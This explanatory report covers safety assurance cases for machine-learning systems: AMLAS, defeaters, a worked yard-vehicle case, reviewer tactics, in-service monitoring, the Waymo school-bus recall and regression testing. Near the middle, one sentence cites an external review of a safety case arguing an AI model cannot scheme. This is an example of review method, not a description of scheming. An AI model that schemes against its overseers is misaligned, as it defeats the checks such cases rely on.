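A reviewer can therefore question the context, the evidence and the inference separately, as *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) recommends. A defeater is a reason for doubt, and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a collision on dry ground. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a badly calibrated speed sensor in a brake test. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim, such as the computer delay that the argument left out.

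### AMLAS, from hazard to component

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for learned components. It produces the part of the assurance case that covers the trained model, and other engineers have to supply the rest. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using the example of a car that has to detect stop signs.

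The hazard is a car that drives into a junction without stopping. Engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They use the number of stop signs on such a journey to work out the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera records each sign in many images. Engineers use the car's top speed and its braking on poor roads to calculate how many of those images need a correct detection, and from how far away. In the example, the detector must find any stop sign within 80 m in 95 percent of the images. Two more requirements limit false detections to under 1 percent of images and position errors to 1.2 m.

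This chain connects the component to the hazard, and it belongs to the first of six stages:

1. *Scoping.* Engineers describe the component, the vehicle and its surroundings, and give the component its safety requirements. The argument assumes that the safety analysis of the whole vehicle identified these requirements correctly.
2. *Requirements.* They restate the requirements in terms that a machine learning team can measure. The example asks for a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90, including in specified amounts of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.
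3. *Data.* The team shows that its data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that do not exist on British roads. It also adds synthetic images because too few show heavy rain.
4. *Learning.* Developers record why they chose each type of model and training method, then compare the candidates on internal test data.
5. *Verification.* Testers who are independent of the developers use data that the developers have not seen, with a deliberately high share of difficult cases. They add formal proofs where the model is small enough.
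6. *Deployment.* Engineers repeat the tests on the vehicle's own computer, where a compressed version of the model may be less accurate, and plan how to monitor the assumptions in service.

At the end of each stage, the team writes part of the argument by filling in a GSN template. If a stage fails, the team goes back to an earlier one.

The wording of the 95 percent requirement matters because, if testers treat it as an average over all images, a detector that never finds one sign in 20 can pass. The second stage has a similar weakness, since mAP combines all three requirements in one score, though Paterson and colleagues do ask for a justification that a model with the required score also meets the original requirements. The yard's developers could avoid translating requirements into mAP by measuring the share of encounters in which a detection comes too late.

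*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS case for SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. The ODD covers only rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for this small ODD, the case includes the 34 documents, data sets and other items that AMLAS calls for. The model must recognise a pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision within 4 s. At 70 km/h a car travels 78 m in that time, which fits the 80 m range in several of the other requirements. In 99 percent of five-image sequences, the model must also miss a pedestrian in no more than one image, so a good average is not enough if the model loses some pedestrians for half a second.

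SMIRK's required accuracy of 93 percent has a weaker basis. Borg and colleagues took the figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then tested whether it worked for their system and found that it did. A reviewer could fairly ask why 93 percent is enough, given the hazards the system must control.

### Adapting the method to a trained policy

The University of York wrote AMLAS for supervised learning, which relies on fixed data sets. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues replace the data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification, because a reinforcement learning policy generates its own experience. Their requirements also cover whole journeys rather than single commands.

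In one example, a simulated delivery vehicle must reach its destination in at least 60 percent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10 percent of missions. The verification team ran 500 missions from random positions and 250 that began close to the obstacle.

| Result | Random start | Start near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 60.8% | 57.6% |
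| Average time in unsafe zones | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Hit the obstacle | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle breaks two requirements when it starts near the obstacle, and they send it back to the third stage. It would have passed on the general tests alone. A strict reviewer would add that, with so few missions, chance could explain both the pass at 60.8 percent and the failure at 57.6 percent. The limit of 20 steps applies to every mission, but the team compared it with an average, and missions that average 15.5 steps can include many far above 20. The vehicle may therefore have broken this requirement from random starting positions too.

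The team also checked a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle. Two of the formal properties, as printed, swap the codes for "reached the destination" and "hit the obstacle", but the reported results are clearly for the intended properties. AMLAS calls for a justification that each formal property expresses the requirement behind it, and a reviewer who reads that justification closely should catch such errors.

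### An argument for failures that depend on context

Smith and colleagues published a pattern that nearly meets the yard's needs. For each output of a learned component, developers argue either that it is harmless when accurate or that the system masks it once it crosses the safety threshold. The masking argument explicitly assumes that the system can detect the crossing. A separate branch covers the causes, such as known hazardous conditions missing from the training data. Developers repeat the pattern for each hazard but not for each operating condition, so the yard vehicle's case also needs more specific claims.

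| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The list of operating conditions is complete enough | Hazard analysis, checked against a year of yard records | Staff hose down the loading bay on sunny days, so the ground is wet without rain |
| Each failure threshold follows from a hazard | Stopping-distance calculations, with brake tests in each condition | Brakes reach only 2.2 m/s² on wet ground, not the assumed 2.5 m/s² |
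| Each condition meets its share of the risk target | Enough encounters in each condition, with every failure counted | A failure rate above the limit in one condition |
| The vehicle detects when it leaves these conditions and responds safely | Trials that cross each boundary, including slow changes | A rain sensor that takes 20 minutes to register drizzle |
| The developers have examined the masked errors | A log of harmless errors, recalculated for every permitted condition | A logged delay that would have caused a collision with hot brakes |

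The vehicle meets its target if the first four claims are true and the limits for all conditions add up to no more than that target. The claim about masked errors is a check on the others. For example, a late detection that did no harm when the brakes were cool may show that a threshold is wrong or that testers have neglected a condition.

The first claim is the hardest to support, because no amount of evidence can show that a list of conditions has no gaps. "Complete enough" needs a testable definition. The parties could agree that two independent teams must each draw up a list, and that three months of new yard records must contain no condition missing from the combined list. Some doubt will remain, and it should be recorded in the case.

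### A fragment for the yard vehicle

The example assurance case below supports operating the vehicle on dry ground. It covers only failures to stop in time for an obstacle, because false braking has a separate risk allowance. The vehicle uses the monitor that shares a camera with the learned controller.

- *Claim 1.* The vehicle is safe enough to work on dry ground in this yard.
  - *Context.* The site map, a top speed of 10 m/s, the agreed definition of a failure, and the version of the ODD that the parties signed before testing.
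  - *Assumption.* The operator tests the brakes every shift and replaces worn tyres.
  - *Strategy.* Argue from the conditions, thresholds, failure rate, boundary and masked errors.
- *Claim 2.* The list of dry conditions is complete enough. *Evidence:* the two teams' lists and three months of yard records.
- *Claim 3.* For a person in view at 30 m, the vehicle can tolerate a delay of 1.5 s, or 1.25 s with hot brakes. *Evidence:* brake tests at both temperatures.
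- *Claim 4.* The vehicle fails in no more than 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of dry encounters. *Evidence:* 270,000 dry encounters without a failure.
- *Claim 5.* The vehicle stops work within two minutes of the ground becoming wet. *Evidence:* 60 successful trials with sprinklers, from drizzle to heavy rain.
- *Claim 6.* No masked error in the log would have caused a failure in a permitted dry condition. *Evidence:* the log, recalculated for hot brakes.
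- *Claim 7.* The vehicle is safe enough to work on wet ground. *Defeated:* it fails in 6 × 10⁻⁴ of wet encounters, six times the limit.

Claim 4 covers the vehicle with its monitor switched on. The controller alone would probably have failed the test for this claim, but the monitor catches most of its failures on dry ground. In wet conditions, water on the lens blinds both the controller and the monitor, so the same design does not satisfy Claim 7.

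Claim 5 matters because the vehicle will always meet some people on wet ground before it stops work. Suppose rain begins 100 times a year while the vehicle is working, and the vehicle takes two minutes to stop work each time. At 2.5 encounters an hour, it has about eight wet encounters a year, alongside 4,500 dry ones. With a wet failure rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴, the overall rate is at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, below the target of 2 × 10⁻⁵. If a slow rain sensor extends the delay to 20 minutes, there are about 83 wet encounters a year, and the overall rate could reach 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, which would invalidate the case for dry ground.

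### Three remedies for wet ground

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) lists several ways to make a learned function less critical. Engineers can restrict it so that dangerous situations become rarer or less severe, or add a monitor and a safe fallback. They can also replace the learned function with conventional control. In the yard, a ban on wet operation and a lower speed are restrictions, while an independent sensor would strengthen the monitor.

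| Remedy | Effect on wet ground | Cost | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on wet operation | Wet encounters only at the start of a shower | Loss of about a tenth of the vehicle's work | Prompt detection of wet ground and a safe stop |
| Limit of 5 m/s | Stopping distance of 7.5 m, down from 25 m | Driving takes twice as long in the wet | At least five in six of the former failures become safe stops |
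| Radar for the monitor | Failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ if the monitor catches 95 percent of failures | New hardware, and possibly more false braking | Radar rarely misses the people whom the camera misses |

The ban is the easiest option to justify because it needs no new evidence about the model, but it may not be the safest overall. If people drive the goods in the rain instead, the ban reduces risk only when they drive more safely than the vehicle would. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) makes the general point that excessive constraints can reduce safety.

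At 5 m/s, the vehicle can tolerate a detection delay of 4.5 s for a person who comes into view at 30 m, compared with 0.5 s at 10 m/s, so most late detections would be harmless. The vehicle could still hit someone the model never detects, but with a quarter of the energy. The developers can estimate the benefit from the records of failed wet tests by counting how many people the model had detected by the time the vehicle was 7.5 m from them. They then need new tests at the lower speed, partly because faster trucks may come up behind.

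Radar lets the vehicle keep its speed, but it needs the most evidence, about 29,000 wet encounters, to show that the monitor catches at least 90 percent of failures. Both the radar and the lower speed limit rely on the rain sensor.

The operator could start with the ban and collect data in wet conditions during supervised trials. If most failures turn out to be late detections, the lower speed is the better permanent fix. If the model often misses people completely, the vehicle needs the radar at any speed.

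### How reviewers attack a case

Reviewers often have to find the argument in a large set of documents before they can judge it. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) adds that people who write assurance cases tend to assume reviewers know the system as well as they do. A reviewer of the yard vehicle's case could start by asking for the raw counts, with the date and condition of every run.

With those counts, the reviewer can recalculate the failure rate in each condition and see whether any is much worse than the average. The condition labels also need checking. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some clear-day results as foggy dawn, even a few mislabelled results made their detector look noticeably better in that condition, because they had only 22 genuine foggy-dawn observations.

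The dates show whether the developers redrew the operational design domain (ODD) to exclude their failures. If the log contains 1,000 runs and the assurance case reports 350, the reviewer should ask what happened in the other 650 and whether the ODD already excluded their conditions when those runs took place.

For a simulator, the reviewer should look for validation in the conditions the argument depends on, such as wet ground. SMIRK has a related limit because Borg and colleagues used simple shapes, such as boxes, cones and spheres, to represent objects that are not pedestrians. A system that ignores a sphere may still brake for a rubbish bin, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that simulated data particularly weaken this kind of test.

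A claim that two parts fail independently should be backed by a count of how often both failed in the same encounter. SMIRK's anomaly detector examines the same camera image as its pedestrian detector. It is meant to prevent braking for things that are not pedestrians, so it offers no protection when the pedestrian detector misses someone. It could also add to the misses by rejecting a real person who looks unlike the training data. An argument that counted it as a second layer of protection against both hazards would be wrong about missed pedestrians.

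Developers can also choose a threshold after seeing the results. Suppose that in 30,000 wet encounters with a person in view at 30 m, 12 detections are more than 0.5 s late and none is more than 1 s late. A threshold of 0.5 s gives a failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴, four times the limit, while a threshold of 1 s gives no failures. The stopping distance on wet ground allows a delay of only 0.5 s, so the reviewer can reject the 1 s threshold without knowing why the developers chose it. If a threshold can't be derived in this way, the only safeguard is a dated record showing that it was set before the results were seen.

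### Confirmation bias and Assurance 2.0

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, so they look for evidence that supports their claim and may interpret doubtful results in its favour. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that some critics see this confirmation bias as a weakness of assurance cases. Outside reviewers help, but they tend to arrive late, when changes are expensive.

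Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 partly as a reply to this criticism. Developers record every serious doubt, called a defeater, in the case itself, and how they dealt with it. They can show that the doubt was mistaken, change the system or the argument, or accept the doubt openly as a residual risk. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the case is incomplete until they have done one of these for every defeater.

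Developers must also ask whether their evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure of this, for a claim *c* and evidence *e*, is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)).

The score is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the claim is that the yard vehicle fails in 10⁻⁵ of wet encounters, and the alternative is that it fails in 10⁻³. The score is 0 for a thousand dry runs without a failure, because that result is equally likely under both hypotheses. For wet runs without a failure, it is 0.15 after 300 runs and 0.90 after 3,000. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally recommend calculating such figures, because they think rough judgements of "low", "medium" and "high" are enough to expose weak evidence.

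This habit also improves the wording of claims. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the claim that a system "passed *N* tests". Almost any system will eventually pass *N* tests if its developers ignore the failures, so the claim has to be that the system passed *N* tests in succession and that nobody saw any other failures.

A countercase is a more demanding exercise in which a separate team argues that the system is unsafe. The team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how a team used this approach on a safety case for an AI model. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns, so that reviewers' first impressions didn't influence one another. The team then checked the scope and the logic, weighed the evidence and searched for counterclaims. Finally, it brainstormed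 countercases and developed the three most promising. For the yard vehicle, a team might start from the claim that the vehicle will hit a night-shift worker within a year, then look for the conditions that would make this true.

Recording doubts does not remove bias, because the same team may choose which doubts to record and decide when it has answered them. The practice is also far from universal. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of publications and often found partial assurance cases that did not mention defeaters. It had only six safety arguments to analyse, some of them from its own team.

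An assessor also cannot rely on a single confidence figure for the whole case. If the yard vehicle's main claim depends on five independent claims, each with 95 percent confidence, the combined confidence is only 77 percent. If the claims are not independent, the total doubt could be as high as 25 percent. More elaborate calculations have not solved the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study in which Graydon and Holloway varied the original examples for 12 proposed methods and found that every method could produce implausible results.

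The evidence that assurance cases lead to better decisions is weaker than the arguments for them. Bloomfield and Rushby report "some success" in training engineers and managers in their ideas. Paterson and colleagues point to uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, including the independent work on SMIRK, but say their own evaluation is still under way and expect its findings to be qualitative. These reports show that engineers can apply the methods, but do not compare decisions made with and without an assurance case. A direct test would give two groups of assessors the same evidence with the same hidden flaws, give only one group a structured case, and count the flaws each group found.

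## Using service data and requalifying after a change

An assurance case that is accurate when the parties sign it can be wrong a year later. The operator may add night shifts or change the workers' clothing, the brakes wear, and the developers will want to update the model. Service data can show whether the claims still hold if the vehicles record enough to check them.

### What to record

Failures are too rare to be useful on their own. Ten yard vehicles together have 45,000 dry encounters a year, so a fleet that fails exactly at the dry limit of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter would average about one failure every two years. Engineers also need more frequent signs of trouble, such as late detections that did no harm, small stopping margins and monitor activations, including needless ones.

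For each such event, the vehicle should save the camera images, model outputs, commands, speed, ground and light conditions, brake temperature and software version. It should also count ordinary encounters in each condition and save a random sample of them in full. The sample matters because a model can make errors with high confidence on something new. If a supplier starts wrapping pallets in reflective film, the monitor may not flag it, but an engineer reviewing the sample will notice the film. The operator also needs site cameras or near-miss reports from workers to find out about people the model never detected.

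*Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter from the US road safety regulator NHTSA to the robotaxi company Waymo, shows what an investigator asks for after an incident. For each incident, NHTSA wanted the software and hardware version, the time and place, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD), and when it had requested remote help. Waymo had to supply video from at least 30 seconds before a possible violation to 30 seconds after it. NHTSA also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, because calculating a failure rate requires the number of encounters as well as the number of incidents.

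### Tying measurements to claims

EASA has two objectives for monitoring in service. Under SA-02, applicants identify which data to record so they can detect events and trends that erode the safety margin and check that design assumptions still hold, especially those about the ODD. They must also protect the data's integrity. Under SA-03, they define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. The data must cover near misses and be detailed enough to trace a root cause. EASA suggests that applicants rerun the original safety assessment with service data to see whether the system still meets its safety objectives.

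The American standard UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each attached to a particular claim in the assurance case. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the developers have to treat the claim as doubtful and correct either the vehicle or the argument. An overall accident rate cannot replace these indicators, because it can stay low even after one of the claims has become false.

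The yard vehicle's case for dry ground could have these indicators:

| Claim | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The list of dry conditions is complete enough | Sampled encounters in a condition missing from the list | One |
| The vehicle can tolerate a delay of 1.5 s | Deceleration in hard stops with cool brakes | Any stop below 5 m/s² |
| It fails in no more than 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of dry encounters | Dry detections more than 0.3 s late | 20 per quarter across ten vehicles |
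| It stops work within two minutes of the ground becoming wet | Time from wet ground to standstill | Any time over two minutes |

Suppose one dry detection in 1,000 was more than 0.3 s late during qualification. The fleet should then have about 11 late detections per quarter. With a threshold of 20, chance alone would trigger the indicator in roughly one quarter out of 86. If the true rate doubled, the indicator would reach the threshold within one quarter 73 percent of the time. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms, so the parties should choose the threshold before they see any service data.

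### Waymo's school bus recall

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses but then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to an interaction between two parts of the software. One keeps the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The other predicts what other road users intend to do, and a release dated 20 August changed its method. After that change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road. The rule about priority vehicles predated the release and had not caused this behaviour before.

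The first known event took place on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it with the stop arm still out. Waymo found it through its own field monitoring. The recall covered 3,067 cars, and Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault. Its update stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying still for the bus. All affected cars had the update by 17 November.

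Cars continued to pass buses after that. In a 2025 letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, the city's school district, Austin ISD, counted 19 passings by 20 November. Five of them happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of those five cars may not have received the update yet. The 20th citation came by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. In *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, Blad (2026) reports 23 incidents by late January.

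The recall addressed one cause, but there seem to be at least two others. In the Atlanta event that led NHTSA to investigate, a car approached from a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off. Waymo said the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* A new priority rule would not prevent this kind of failure, because the car would still not detect the signals.

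The other cause was a remote assistant's error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes how it happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight on a dry road. The car stopped correctly and sent the assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Testing the driving software alone would not have revealed this failure.

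On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 cars. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date. The update therefore did not end the passings, but it may have made them less frequent. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months before the fix, while the period since then is almost a year, so the weekly rate could have fallen substantially.

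Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Citations are an incomplete measure because someone has to record a car passing a school bus and issue the citation, and most schools close for the summer. Outsiders also cannot calculate the rate of incidents per school bus encounter. NHTSA's filing withholds the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an anonymous blog. Waymo's safety chief told a local station that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, but that figure is national, while the published incident counts come from two school districts.

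### When should a harmless passing have counted?

The first event should already have counted as a failure rather than a masked error, because the car was required to stay stopped until the bus withdrew its signals and did not. NHTSA used the same definition when it asked about any case of a car passing a bus with its stop arm extended, whether or not a child was nearby.

Waymo pointed out in its recall report that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people kept working while the cars passed the buses. This second layer of protection is relevant to severity. But the law makes drivers wait because a child can step out from behind the bus too late for anyone to stop. In one of the Austin cases, the car drove on moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

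Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo also believes its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Human drivers do set a low standard here, and five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. The comparison is relevant to whether the fleet should keep operating, but a Waymo car that passes a stopped school bus has still failed.

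In this case, a masked error would occur if a car wrongly decided it was blocking the bus but stayed put because traffic left it no room to move. If engineers had logged and reviewed such decisions, they might have found the fault before any car passed a bus.

Waymo decided on the update 38 days after the first known event. An indicator with a threshold of one passing would have started the review on 22 September, and the company could have restricted operation while it looked for the cause. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours and says the company refused. Waymo did restrict its cars after two later faults. In the first, described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. NHTSA records tighter weather limits as the interim remedy. In the second, cars risked entering closed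 construction zones on freeways, and NHTSA records that the company restricted freeway driving.

### What triggers requalification

A change to the vehicle or its use calls for requalification if it could make a claim in the assurance case false. Developers don't have to repeat the whole qualification, because each kind of change affects different claims.

| Change | What it can invalidate | Evidence that may still stand |
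|---|---|---|
| New weights | Failure rates in every condition, and how often the monitor catches a failure | Hazard analysis and brake tests |
| New camera | The same rates, and any monitor that uses the images | Hazard analysis and brake tests |
| Heavier vehicle | Failure thresholds, fallback and switching distances | Logged detections, if the camera's view is the same |
| Second yard | The list of conditions and how often each occurs | Failure rates in conditions that match |
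| Ten times as many vehicles | The yearly number of failures, and behaviour when vehicles meet | Failure rates per encounter, if the traffic is similar |

Suppose a heavier vehicle can slow at only 3 m/s² on dry ground. Its stopping distance from 10 m/s is 21.7 m, so if a person is in view 30 m ahead, detection can be at most 0.83 s late, instead of 1.5 s. Engineers can search the old log of masked errors for detections on dry ground that were more than 0.83 s late and predict how often the new vehicle would hit someone.

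Fleet growth is easy to overlook because the individual vehicles don't change. At the agreed target, ten yard vehicles have about one failure a year, and a hundred have about ten. A larger fleet also meets rare conditions more often. NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume* put Waymo's operations at about two million miles a week in 2025. At that rate, a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles comes up about every five weeks. Because every car runs the same software, a new fault reaches the whole fleet at once.

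### Regression tests by condition

Retraining can fix a controller's performance in one condition and worsen it in another because the same weights process every image. Training adjusts these weights to reduce the total error over the training set. If the developers add thousands of rainy images, the new weights may handle rain better but low sun worse, even if the total error falls. Waymo's August release had a comparable effect, although the company describes a new prediction method and does not mention retraining.

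A regression test checks whether a new version can no longer do something the old one could. The yard's developers have recordings of 300,000 staged encounters, each with a person in view at 30 m, and they run both versions of the model on every recording.

| Condition | Encounters | More than 0.5 s late, old version | More than 0.5 s late, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, ordinary light | 250,000 | 25 | 24 |
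| Dry, low sun | 20,000 | 4 | 16 |
| Wet | 30,000 | 30 | 6 |
| All | 300,000 | 59 | 46 |

The new version does better overall and much better in the wet, but it is late four times as often in low sun. If none of the 16 delays exceeds 1.5 s, none would cause a collision on dry ground, so a test that counted only collisions would miss the change.

Running both versions on the same encounters also helps rule out chance as the explanation for a difference. Suppose that in low sun, the new version corrected 3 of the old version's late detections but introduced 15 new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that bad would occur about 0.4 percent of the time. The developers should therefore correct the model or exclude low sun from the ODD.

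Replaying recordings tests the model in the open loop, so developers still need closed-loop runs wherever the timing of commands has changed. They also have to keep some recordings out of development, because if they choose each version by its score on the same encounters, the score gradually stops predicting performance on new ones.

If the regression test finds no losses, the old version's 270,000 failure-free dry encounters can strengthen an assessor's prior confidence in the new version, though they don't directly prove anything about it. Under the conservative Bayesian method, an assessor with 90 percent prior confidence that the new version fails in at most 10⁻⁶ of dry encounters would need about 74,000 new encounters without a failure. The result in low sun would rule out that much prior confidence here.

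### Updates that outrun the evidence

Staging even 74,000 encounters takes about seven weeks at one a minute, day and night, and ten vehicles would need 20 months to accumulate that many in service. A developer who releases a new model every month could not finish either before the next release. Waymo's fleet has the same problem on a larger scale. It drove roughly 22 million miles in the 11 weeks between the faulty release and the first corrected one, but a classical comparison with human drivers requires 275 million miles without a death.

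Recent proposals try to make assurance continuous. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) would extend certification into service by monitoring for drift (changes in the model's inputs or outputs) and overseeing retraining. The framework is conceptual, based on literature, standards and expert interviews, and the paper finds that practical guidance for the operational phase is still vague. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of machine learning in general use. Some describe software that blocks an update if it misses a safety threshold or lacks a record of its origin. Many of the studies offer designs or prototypes, but fewer test them in realistic operation.

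Automation can speed up regression tests and record-keeping, but it cannot make rare encounters happen faster. The objection is therefore correct for claims about very low failure rates, and developers have to update less often or rely less on the model. They can group improvements into a few releases a year and deploy each one to a small part of the fleet first.

Urgent repairs need a different rule, because waiting for full evidence would leave a known fault in service. The yard's parties could agree in advance that a repaired model may work only on dry ground and at 5 m/s until its new trials are complete. At that speed, it could still stop in time if it detected a person in view at 30 m up to 5 s late.
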